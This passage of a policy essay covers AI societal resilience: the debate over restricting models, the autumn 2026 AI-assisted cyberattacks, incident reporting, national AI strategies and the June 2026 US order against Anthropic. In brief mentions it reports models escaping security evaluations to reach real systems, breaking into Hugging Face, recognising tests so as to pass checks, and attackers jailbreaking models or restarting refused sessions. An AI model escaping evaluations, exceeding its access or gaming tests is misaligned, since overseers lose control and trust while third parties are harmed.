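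Countries can get stuck at the third step for a long time. They took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on poor communication between sectors, weak institutions and difficulty coordinating across borders. AI's part in a given harm is also often hard to trace. A doctor can usually link a lung tumour to cigarettes, but a company that has lost money to a convincing scam email may never learn whether a person or a model wrote it.

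### How far the idea has spread

Two international documents took up societal resilience in 2026. One, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, gives it its own section and sorts measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less damage. For example, a company can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb one by splitting its network so that an infection cannot spread, and recover by restoring backups that it keeps offline. It can adapt by reporting the attack to a body that can warn others.

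They conclude that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Routines for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little evidence of how well most measures work against AI. Funding is also limited. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £4 million in total, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, at a time when private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

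Low spending is to be expected, because a hospital that improves its defences also protects its suppliers and patients, who do not pay for the improvements. One weak organisation can also undo the efforts of others. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work.

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus grouped safety research under risk assessment, development and control. In the July 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, which suggests that some of the problem is getting people to use them.

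These endorsements are weaker evidence than they may look. The two are not independent, because Bengio chaired the report and sat on the steering committee of the Consensus. They show that experts now want more work on resilience, but not that resilience succeeds.

### Restrict the models, or strengthen everything else?

Few people in this debate oppose adaptation. The disagreement is about how much governments should also restrict the models, and what to do first.

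Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against relying on restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Even with that advantage, non-proliferation has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and they think the best widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To lengthen that delay, a government would have to control open-weight releases and even paid access to capable models, and it would need wider powers as the technology improved. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

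A society can also spread defences beyond the AI models themselves. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses need help to find and fix their own weaknesses. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. Measures like these work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from software. Security researchers have long used automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools for free, but they ended up being used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They admit that such transitions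 are painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds took down some of the biggest websites.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding rules on the most capable models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), argues that such models now resemble aircraft, which are essential to the economy and can kill many people if somebody designs them badly. He had previously favoured transparency laws, since it was unclear what the dangers would look like. He changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could do to break into computer systems. His proposal has five parts:

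- Qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government can block or reverse a release if those tests show an unacceptable risk.
- That power covers only the four named risks, with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers guard their models' weights against theft and have outsiders try to break in.
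- Developers report serious incidents promptly.

Anthropic would have to pass these tests itself. It also sells closed models, and could gain from rules that held back open-weight competitors.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, but their argument also applies to Amodei's plan. A government can block a model's release in its own country but can do little about a similar model from abroad. A threshold based on computing power will cover fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. They also ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Amodei writes that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than an aeroplane, and that it would then need tougher rules.

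Amodei's supporters can reply that his plan is less extreme than what Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law and thinks the cyber risk is already clear, but his plan puts the burden on developers instead of attackers, so it falls somewhere in the middle of their scale. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that voluntary testing before release could help if it gives defenders time to prepare.

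The case for blocking a release is strongest where a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. In the phishing example, a country can tolerate thousands of successful attacks a year while it improves its defences. It could not do the same with an engineered pandemic, and delaying a release by even six months might be very valuable. A power grid's defences also do little against a model that escapes its developer's control. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model could pass Amodei's checks and still be dangerous.

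How long institutions have to prepare depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. A hospital, for example, could do a good deal in twelve months but very little in three. Kapoor and Narayanan put the lag at a few months at most, the Singapore Consensus at three to twelve months depending on the capability, and the *International AI Safety Report* at less than a year.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out the biggest weakness in the case for resilience, which is that it needs a government that can pass laws, find money, get agencies to cooperate and warn people quickly. They write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at these things, and they suspect that restriction appeals to politicians partly because a president can order it alone. They propose making ordinary government work better, which is sensible but slow. Finland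 has worked on preparedness for over sixty years and still has a national cybersecurity plan with no budget. Amodei's plan also needs a capable government, but perhaps only a single agency with good technical staff to run it.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Events soon came close to testing both arguments. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyber defence within months. At first the defenders seemed to be ahead. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching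 rise in attacks.

Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If both statements are right, the rise began weeks before anyone in authority could see it.

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in with little human help. Security professionals had designed these tools to test defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The most prominent framework, ARTEX, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

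The size of the rise is hard to judge because the official warnings contain few figures. The NCSC's warning gives no count. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns back to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets, but it also gives no total. (The Trump administration has told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" automated attacks on federal, state and local bodies and on critical infrastructure.

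The organisations most at risk were those with old, neglected systems that anyone could reach over the internet. In *Cyber chief*, a November press release from the NCSC, officials blame years of "tech on the cheap". Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker picked the target, told an AI agent to find a way in, and gave it almost no other instructions. The agent found and used a common type of database flaw within 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike explained that attackers often use older open models with weak safeguards, and that they can start a new session if a model refuses.

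The NCSC's officials say standard precautions would prevent nearly everything they have seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the frameworks make so much "noise" on a network that defenders can spot them easily. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement about which defences would have worked, and nobody has published a count of the attacks that patching or monitoring actually stopped. The agency also has some reason to favour these precautions, since it has recommended them for years.

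So far the attacks mostly support Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. Fixing known flaws would have helped a great deal, whereas outside testing of new frontier models would have done nothing about older models that were already public. But the attacks also show how hard resilience is to achieve, since many organisations had not followed the advice to fix these flaws even though it was free and familiar.

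Defenders also may not have the advantage that the history of software tools suggests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI agent can fail a hundred times without consequence, but one that defends a hospital could shut down something patients need. Johnson reports that a wave of outages in the United States already appears to be partly due to the rush to install security fixes.

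Attackers may not keep to old weaknesses. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained no planted flaw. If open-weight models reach that level within a year, basic precautions may no longer be enough. That is a reason to test frontier models early, even if nobody blocks their release, because defenders can learn from the results what is coming. But testing has its own dangers. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of security evaluations and reached real systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

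### Incident reporting and emergency response

The outcome of an attack depends heavily on routines people set up beforehand. Suppose an AI agent starts probing a hospital's booking system at two in the morning. Software detects hundreds of requests a minute, each a slight variation on one that has just failed, a pattern typical of AI agents. It automatically cuts the booking system off from the rest of the network. Staff take bookings on paper the next day while technicians restore the system from an offline copy. The hospital reports the attack to the national cyber agency, which warns other hospitals, and somebody fixes the flaw.

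The FBI's advice covers parts of this routine. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations to contain attacks automatically but have a human approve payments. This division is sensible because containment has to be fast and a mistake causes a few hours of inconvenience, while a payment to a criminal may be impossible to recover.

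The FBI's work on ARTEX shows how reports from victims can help protect other organisations. Investigators worked out what the reported attacks had in common, and on 13 November the bureau published a guide to recognising the tool. On 5 December it added more signs to look for and 102 internet addresses that attackers had used. It told organisations to check the addresses before blocking them, because an address that belonged to an attacker in October may belong to an innocent business by December. Such a list becomes less useful every week, so when one victim reports late, other organisations are less well protected.

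Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment or fear of lawsuits or a falling share price. The Singapore Consensus points to aviation, where competing manufacturers share accident data because a crash hurts them all. Several large AI developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have made a start by signing a European code of practice that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Amodei wants to make prompt reporting a legal duty in the United States.

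Organisations can also prepare before they have anything to report. Earlier in 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told them to get ready for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovered old flaws, according to The Record. To prepare, an organisation needs to know which software it runs and who may approve an update at short notice. By December, the NCSC was advising organisations to install fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet.

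Even a well-prepared organisation may need outside help, and there may not be enough of it. Kobie (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, that some security firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, though others said they could. Emergency services normally rely on most people not having an emergency on the same day. Automated attacks undermine that assumption because one group can attack hundreds of organisations at once. A small hospital or town council that has never hired a security firm is likely to be helped last.

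## How are countries organising the work?

Whether a small hospital gets help depends partly on what its government decided years earlier about who coordinates the work, what to pay for and whom to consult. Singapore, Canada and China have national AI plans that mainly aim to increase its use, with some safety measures attached. The plans differ a good deal in who leads and what counts as success. Ireland's government gets advice from a council that includes employers, unions and community groups. The United States leaves most of the work to companies and states, but in June 2026 the federal government abruptly cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable models. Other countries had already worried about relying on American suppliers, and the cutoff gave them a real case to plan for.

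| | Singapore | Canada | China | Ireland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Council chaired by the prime minister | Ministers, with an advisory council | State Council; planning agency coordinates | Government, with advice from a separate council | Companies and states, with occasional federal orders |
| Time horizon | Research funding to 2030 | Targets for 2031 and 2034 | Targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | National strategy to 2030 | No shared one |
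| Main target | Help 10,000 small firms use AI | 60% of businesses using AI | 90% penetration of smart devices and AI agents | Advice only | No national adoption target |
| Public money | Over S$1bn for research and talent | Over C$2.3bn in new spending | No total in the plan | Advice only | Mostly private investment |
| Roles outside government | Firms; unions help with job changes | Firms, AI institutes, colleges, libraries | Firms, universities, research institutes | Employers, unions, community groups | Developers test models and set standards |
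| Safety content | Guidance, testing, research | Planned privacy and online safety laws; C$50m for a safety institute | Monitoring and emergency systems; a general AI law in preparation | Ethics, foresight, literacy, public debate | State laws; early government access to models |
| Results so far | 70 AI centres | Starting figures | 78 international standards | – | – |

### Who is in charge

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, launched the country's current AI strategy in December 2023 and became chair of a new National AI Council in February 2026. *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a factsheet from the digital ministry (MDDI), sets out ten priorities for the next stage: industry, government, research, specialist talent, the skills of ordinary workers, the local AI community, computing power, data, trust and international cooperation.

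The council concentrates on "missions" to transform advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity (mainly air and sea transport). Teo (2026) says in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* that these sectors make up over 40 per cent of the economy. One of her examples is Changi Airport, where a new terminal will make room for about 50 million more passengers a year. The airport also needs a new air traffic system that can handle more flights safely, because extra gates won't help if controllers cannot fit in more landings. Airlines, software firms, controllers and several public bodies would presumably have to agree on the system. A prime minister can settle disputes between them, whereas Finland's Security Committee can only advise and coordinate. The drawback is that few people in government are well placed to tell a prime minister that his programme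 is failing.

Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is close to the prime minister but has no authority. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a body that gives "independent, practical" advice, with a small staff in the department that serves the prime minister. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for decisions. Mark Carney will help set the agenda and wants the council to pay particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026). That focus is sensible, since work tends to get lost in those overlaps. But the government had already appointed AI advisory groups on labour and culture, the latter with 14 members, according to Nichols's *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*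 (2026). The new council is at least the fourth, and ministers could easily get conflicting advice from them.

China's plan is the broadest. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued "opinions" on the AI Plus initiative to every province and ministry. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and foreign relations (State Council, 2025). The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinates the work. Provinces adapt the plan to local conditions, and the central government then promotes successful methods elsewhere. The opinions do not divide the national targets among the provinces, so a province with car factories and one that mostly farms can carry out the plan quite differently.

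This is a reasonable way to experiment, and the opinions explicitly call for systems that tolerate trial and error. But it may be less good at finding harm, because officials who want their province to become a national model have much more reason to publicise successes than to report failures, such as a hospital's diagnostic software missing tumours.

No one has a comparable role in the United States. The White House's July 2025 AI action plan is mostly about removing barriers to innovation, building infrastructure and exporting American technology. Developers largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for release. States have passed much of the binding law, such as a 2025 California act that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

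### Who has a seat

Canada's council has 13 members. Five come from universities or research institutes: the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Sanja Fidler, the economist Ajay Agrawal, the AI governance researcher Gillian Hadfield, and Valérie Pisano of the Montreal AI institute Mila. Four come from finance. Jordan Jacobs co-founded a venture capital firm, Louis Vachon is a former banker, John Graham runs the investment arm of the Canada Pension Plan, and Patrick Pichette is a venture capitalist and former Google executive. Michelle Zatlyn co-founded the internet company Cloudflare, and Eric Lamarre advises the consulting firm McKinsey. The other two come from government. Jody Thomas was national security adviser, and Thomas Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary before he became a senator.

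In an October 2026 open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, the campaign AI by All sorts the council's members by sector and objects that none represents a union, a school, a charity or an Indigenous organisation. It argues that the council lacks people who know how social policy works, how technology affects young people's mental health, or how inequality becomes entrenched. The campaign wants permanent seats for civil society and a separate arrangement with Indigenous governments.

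The government can point out that it received more than 11,000 submissions on its strategy, took advice from a 28-member task force and has a separate council on labour. AI by All dismisses the consultation of autumn 2025 as a 30-day "sprint". The criticism is reasonable, because people who answer a consultation comment once, while council members can follow up a year later. The council's membership also matters because the council advises on faster adoption and on building up "national champions", and some investors could gain from both. Coleman (2026), in *Canada*, a hostile blog post, calls the council "a boardroom". That is unfair to Bengio and Hadfield, who have spent years on AI risk, but a supporter of a whole-of-society approach would still want the council to represent more of society.

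Ireland already has a more suitable body for this. Its National Economic and Social Council (NESC) brings together employers, unions, farmers, community groups and others to advise the government on long-term policy. In NESC's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), the council makes five main points:

- Adoption should start from a clear need. A county council that wants a chatbot, for instance, would first find out why people ring, and might discover that it only needs a clearer form.
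- Ethical principles are useful only once people turn them into working tools, and organisations need staff who can do that.
- Governments should look ahead for new developments, plan for several possible futures, and change their rules as evidence comes in.
- AI literacy is a form of national infrastructure that needs continual upkeep.
- Experts cannot settle AI's place in society by themselves, so the public should debate which trade-offs are acceptable and where to draw red lines.

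The last point addresses who decides how much harm a society will accept, which the other plans mostly leave out. However, NESC cannot make anyone follow its advice, and agreement among many groups takes time. Its April 2026 report still named GPT-5.2, from the previous December, as OpenAI's newest model, and said that AI agents "frequently fail". By the autumn, criminals were using agents to break into organisations with almost no human help.

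Singapore's MDDI promises "tripartite" efforts by the government, employers and unions to redesign jobs and move workers into new ones. China's State Council wants propaganda to create "a good atmosphere of collective participation throughout society". Its plan gives companies and universities many tasks, but citizens are mostly expected to use the technology and learn about it.

### What the targets count

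*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), sets a headline target of raising business adoption of AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. The starting figure comes from Statistics Canada, which found that 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. According to the strategy, 14.5 per cent planned to do so by mid-2026.

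That would be a rise of 2.5 percentage points in a year. To get from 12 to 60 per cent in nine years, adoption has to rise by an average of

(60 − 12) ÷ 9 ≈ 5.3 points a year,

or about twice as fast. It is also about twice as fast as electric motors spread through American factories between 1909 and 1929, though the comparison is loose because those figures measure machine power instead of firms, and a subscription to an AI service is much easier to buy than a new factory. If Canada succeeds, it will have gone well beyond the present Nordic leaders, where ISED puts adoption among small and medium-sized firms at 29 to 42 per cent.

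The target could be much easier to meet if the survey counted any use of an AI tool. Elsewhere in the strategy, ministers promise that 60 per cent of businesses "will have adopted AI tools". Nearly half of small and medium-sized business owners have already experimented with generative AI, so such a survey might show Canada most of the way there. Among firms that do not use AI, 78 per cent told Statistics Canada that they could not see how it would benefit their goods or services. ISED calls this "a translation problem", but some of those firms may be right that AI would not benefit what they sell.

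Some of Canada's other targets are unclear too. ISED gives the number of new jobs by 2031 as "up to" 250,000 in its list of outcomes and "over" 250,000 later on. It also expects a 3 per cent increase in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion. Canada's economy produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, so the two figures are consistent only if the C$200 billion is a total over several years.

China's percentages instead refer to the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, which the State Council wants to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Its examples of smart devices include internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The State Council's opinions do not explain how to measure penetration, or whether 70 per cent means a share of people, firms or devices. They set no numerical target for 2035, when China is to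 have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and "smart society".

Suppose a bakery buys a phone with a built-in AI assistant and uses it once a week to write an advertisement. In China, the phone would probably count towards the 70 per cent. In Canada, the bakery might not count at all, because it does not use AI to make or sell bread. Singapore aims to help 10,000 small and medium-sized firms use AI "meaningfully", so whether the bakery counted there would depend on whether a government programme had helped it and whether officials considered a weekly advertisement meaningful use. Because the countries count different things, China's 70 per cent cannot be compared directly with Canada's 12 per cent.

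None of these headline targets concerns harm. Canada could meet its main goal of 60 per cent even if losses to AI-enabled fraud doubled every year. A safety target would be harder to set, partly because few countries count the relevant harms, but it would be possible. Road safety agencies, for example, have published death rates alongside traffic figures for decades.

### Where safety comes in

Canada will spend most of its new AI funding on adoption and industry. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) lists C$700 million towards companies' computing costs, C$500 million for regional agencies that help businesses adopt AI, and C$500 million for a fund to back promising start-ups. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models and tracks new risks, will get C$50 million, about 2 per cent of the total.

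Budgets understate how much the government plans to do on safety, because a good law can cost very little. The government also promises stronger privacy law, an online safety law that covers chatbots and deepfakes, and a certificate for trustworthy AI products, but it has not yet delivered them. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that an earlier attempt at a comprehensive AI law failed to pass. The start-up fund lets the government take shares in AI companies while also buying from them, which may make ministers reluctant to announce that one of those companies' products is dangerous.

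Canada's AI literacy programme serves both safety and adoption. Only 24 per cent of Canadians report any AI training, and in a survey of 47 countries Canada came 44th for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. The government plans free basic courses for everyone, with material for a million students starting college or university and for more than 3,000 teachers. Public libraries will help to reach rural and northern areas. People will learn to recognise misinformation, bias and privacy risks, which should make them safer. But ISED's main argument is that understanding AI will lead Canadians to trust it and therefore use it. Good teaching might equally make some people more suspicious, which would protect them from bad products but make the adoption target harder to meet.

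Only one of Singapore's ten priorities is mainly about safety, but some of the work behind it is unusually practical. In January 2026 the government published a guide to managing AI agents, and by May it had revised it with examples from companies such as PwC and Workday. Officials try out agents in restricted settings before relying on them. Teo describes the approach as setting expectations, watching what happens and adjusting. This approach is quick and deals directly with how organisations use AI, but it depends on companies choosing to follow guidance, and those that help write a guide are probably the ones that least need it.

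Security is the last of 14 numbered tasks in the opinions from China's State Council. The State Council mentions the risks from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms, and it wants a national system for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. It also wants to improve China's existing security assessments for AI and its system for filing details with the state. China does not yet have a single national AI law, but on 3 November 2026 its planning agency promised faster work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026; roughly, "China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation"). At the same news conference, officials said they would extend AI Plus to more industries through the five-year plan for 2026–30, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

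China has also worked on technical standards, which can matter as much as laws because companies build products to fit them. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 29 of the 78 cover common matters such as data, security and trustworthiness, while the other 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and factories. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline about the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. The number of standards is a poor guide to their effect, however, because some may go unused.

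### The American order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is for the general public, while only selected organisations can use Mythos. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

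Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow. It said someone had asked the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that the few flaws the model found were minor, already known and within the ability of other public models to find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government's letter gave no details that would let an outsider judge.

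Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter's legal basis was export law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes extending that law to the mere use of a model as unprecedented.

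The standoff lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and both models were back online by 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early versions of future models to test. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

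Kapoor and Narayanan suspected that restriction appeals to politicians because a president can order it alone, and that is largely what happened here. Anthropic, which wants officials to have the power to block dangerous models, objected that the government had used that power without a clear and fair process set out in law. Anthropic was probably right about the process, whatever the truth about the jailbreak. The dispute led one company to make a set of promises, but rivals that haven't made them would be free to behave differently.

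*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* describes talks about a scheme for "trusted partners", to which Washington had not committed. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside. A government that spends ten years putting AI into its hospitals and tax offices therefore also gives foreign suppliers, and their governments, some power over those services.

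Canada's strategy, published eight days before the order, warns that dependence on foreign models could give others leverage. Canada had already formed an alliance with Germany in February to share models and computing facilities. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a package that would involve about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and software over a decade. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from, and Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strict standard of European control. Britain has announced a £500 million fund for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under national control, although the law firm Mishcon de Reya judges that nothing available domestically can match the two Anthropic models.

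The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the episode as a lasting risk for planners. It cites earlier cases, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. It adds that a data centre on French soil gives little protection if the service running in it is American, because the supplier can still switch it off. The council wants every organisation to keep an up-to-date assessment of its dependence, and governments to buy more European technology and build up their own research on frontier models.

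Whether Europe needs its own frontier models is disputed. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe might do better with smaller and cheaper models, and she doubted that a gap of a few percentage points in capability would justify an expensive race. The French council thinks giving up on developing the most capable models would be risky, and mentions cybersecurity. Both could be right about different tasks, since a clinic can use last year's model to book appointments, but a national cyber agency may need the best one available to find flaws before attackers do.

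The damage in June was probably small, since the models had been out for only a few days and customers could go back to older ones. A longer cut-off, or one that covered everything a supplier sells, would be much worse, and the danger grows as adoption plans succeed. An organisation can prepare without a national champion by keeping a contract with a second supplier, running an open-weight model on its own machines for the most important tasks, and making sure that some staff can still do the work by hand. These precautions cost little compared with €422 billion, and they also help when a supplier goes bankrupt or has an ordinary technical failure.

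### State-led, council-led and market-led

China's state-led model has the advantage of reach, because one document can set every province and ministry to work. The same planning agency coordinates AI adoption and promises the law meant to restrain it. This may help make adoption and the law consistent, but it also leaves people outside the government with few ways to insist on safety if the two conflict.

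The council-led countries differ in how much power their councils have and how broad their membership is. Singapore's council can get things done because the prime minister chairs it, Canada's can only advise the country's prime minister, and Ireland's has the widest membership and the least power. A council with Singapore's authority and Ireland's membership would come closer to a whole-of-society approach than any of these. It might also be slow and quarrelsome, since unions and employers who disagree about job losses would still disagree with a prime minister as chair.

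The American market-led model has the real advantage of allowing plenty of experiment. High schools spread across the United States without a national plan, and a state that passes a bad AI law does limited damage while other states learn from it. But unlike a high school, which served the town that built it, a frontier model reaches every state on the day of its release. When a model alarmed federal officials, they had no agreed procedure and used an export law written for other purposes.

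There is very little evidence yet on which model works best. Singapore has 70 AI centres, but that number does not show whether they have made anybody more productive or safer. Canada's figures describe the country before its plan began, although it has asked Statistics Canada to track AI's effects on jobs, the economy and society. It has also promised to keep the plan under review, but has not given a date. The earliest big test will be China's target for 2027, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether China has met it unless the government publishes how it measures penetration.

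## Who is responsible for what, and who holds them to it?

Finland names a ministry for each of its 56 tasks, but much of the work of integrating AI falls to companies, city governments, insurers, professions and unions that ministers don't control. Each has its own reasons to help or hold back. A plan that asks them all to do their part will meet little opposition, at least until it specifies what each must do and what happens to those who don't do it.

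### What each party can do

In most countries only the national parliament can decide who pays when a product causes harm. Hungary's did so in December 2025, when it adopted new liability rules to implement an EU directive that covers software and AI. Such a law costs the treasury little, because companies and their insurers pay the claims, but ministers risk angering industries they want to attract. Less than four months before the directive's deadline, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

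A city can try out a rule that a national parliament is not ready to pass. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain kinds of software to commission a yearly audit for bias and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so the missing audits don't prove that the others broke it. The city got credit for acting first, but it has to pay for enforcement from the same budget as its schools and rubbish collection.

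Only developers can retrain their models, and often only they know what a model did in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Disclosure lets others learn from a failure, but it also attracts regulators, so a developer has a reason to keep quiet if it expects to get away with it.

Companies that deploy AI decide what it may access. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). An AI agent is a system that plans and uses tools to carry out a task, such as paying a bill. The block avoids some security risks and perhaps also stops Meta, whose Muse agent is among those blocked, from coming between the bank and its customers, but it disappoints customers who wanted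 the help. Four of the largest American banks adopted much the same policy within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Insurers can encourage care by charging careless customers more. American motor insurers have paid for crash tests for decades because safer cars mean fewer claims. But some insurers' first response to AI has been to avoid covering it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the customer to pay for any harm, or the victim if the customer can't. Insurers also have few past AI losses from which to work out a fair premium.

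Professions can hold individual members to account. The American Bar Association told lawyers in July 2024 that they remain responsible for work they produce with generative AI, and state authorities can suspend a lawyer who cites invented cases in a court filing. Strict rules protect a profession's reputation, but the members who fund the professional body may not welcome them.

A union can stop work. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. They gave up almost five months of pay, and the contract protects only the writers it covers.

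Charities and foundations can pay for work that has no customers and wins no votes. The funder Coefficient Giving, for example, helped pay for a method of judging what companies do for society's resilience. But donors choose the causes, and the public cannot vote them out.

### A framework for companies

That method comes from Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, published in August. Most ratings of AI companies concern the few that train frontier models. Simons and colleagues look instead at companies that turn models into agents and supply them to others, because those companies settle how much an agent may do by default and who can stop it. They adapted a framework that other researchers had designed for countries and tried out on Australia. Their version has 16 indicators:

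| Capacity | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (how exposed the company leaves others) | How widely its agents work, and in what critical settings; how much they may do without approval; whether it presents them as workers or as tools; which uses it rules out |
| Coping (help once something has failed) | Ways to halt an agent; logs of what it did; human review of risky decisions; repair or compensation |
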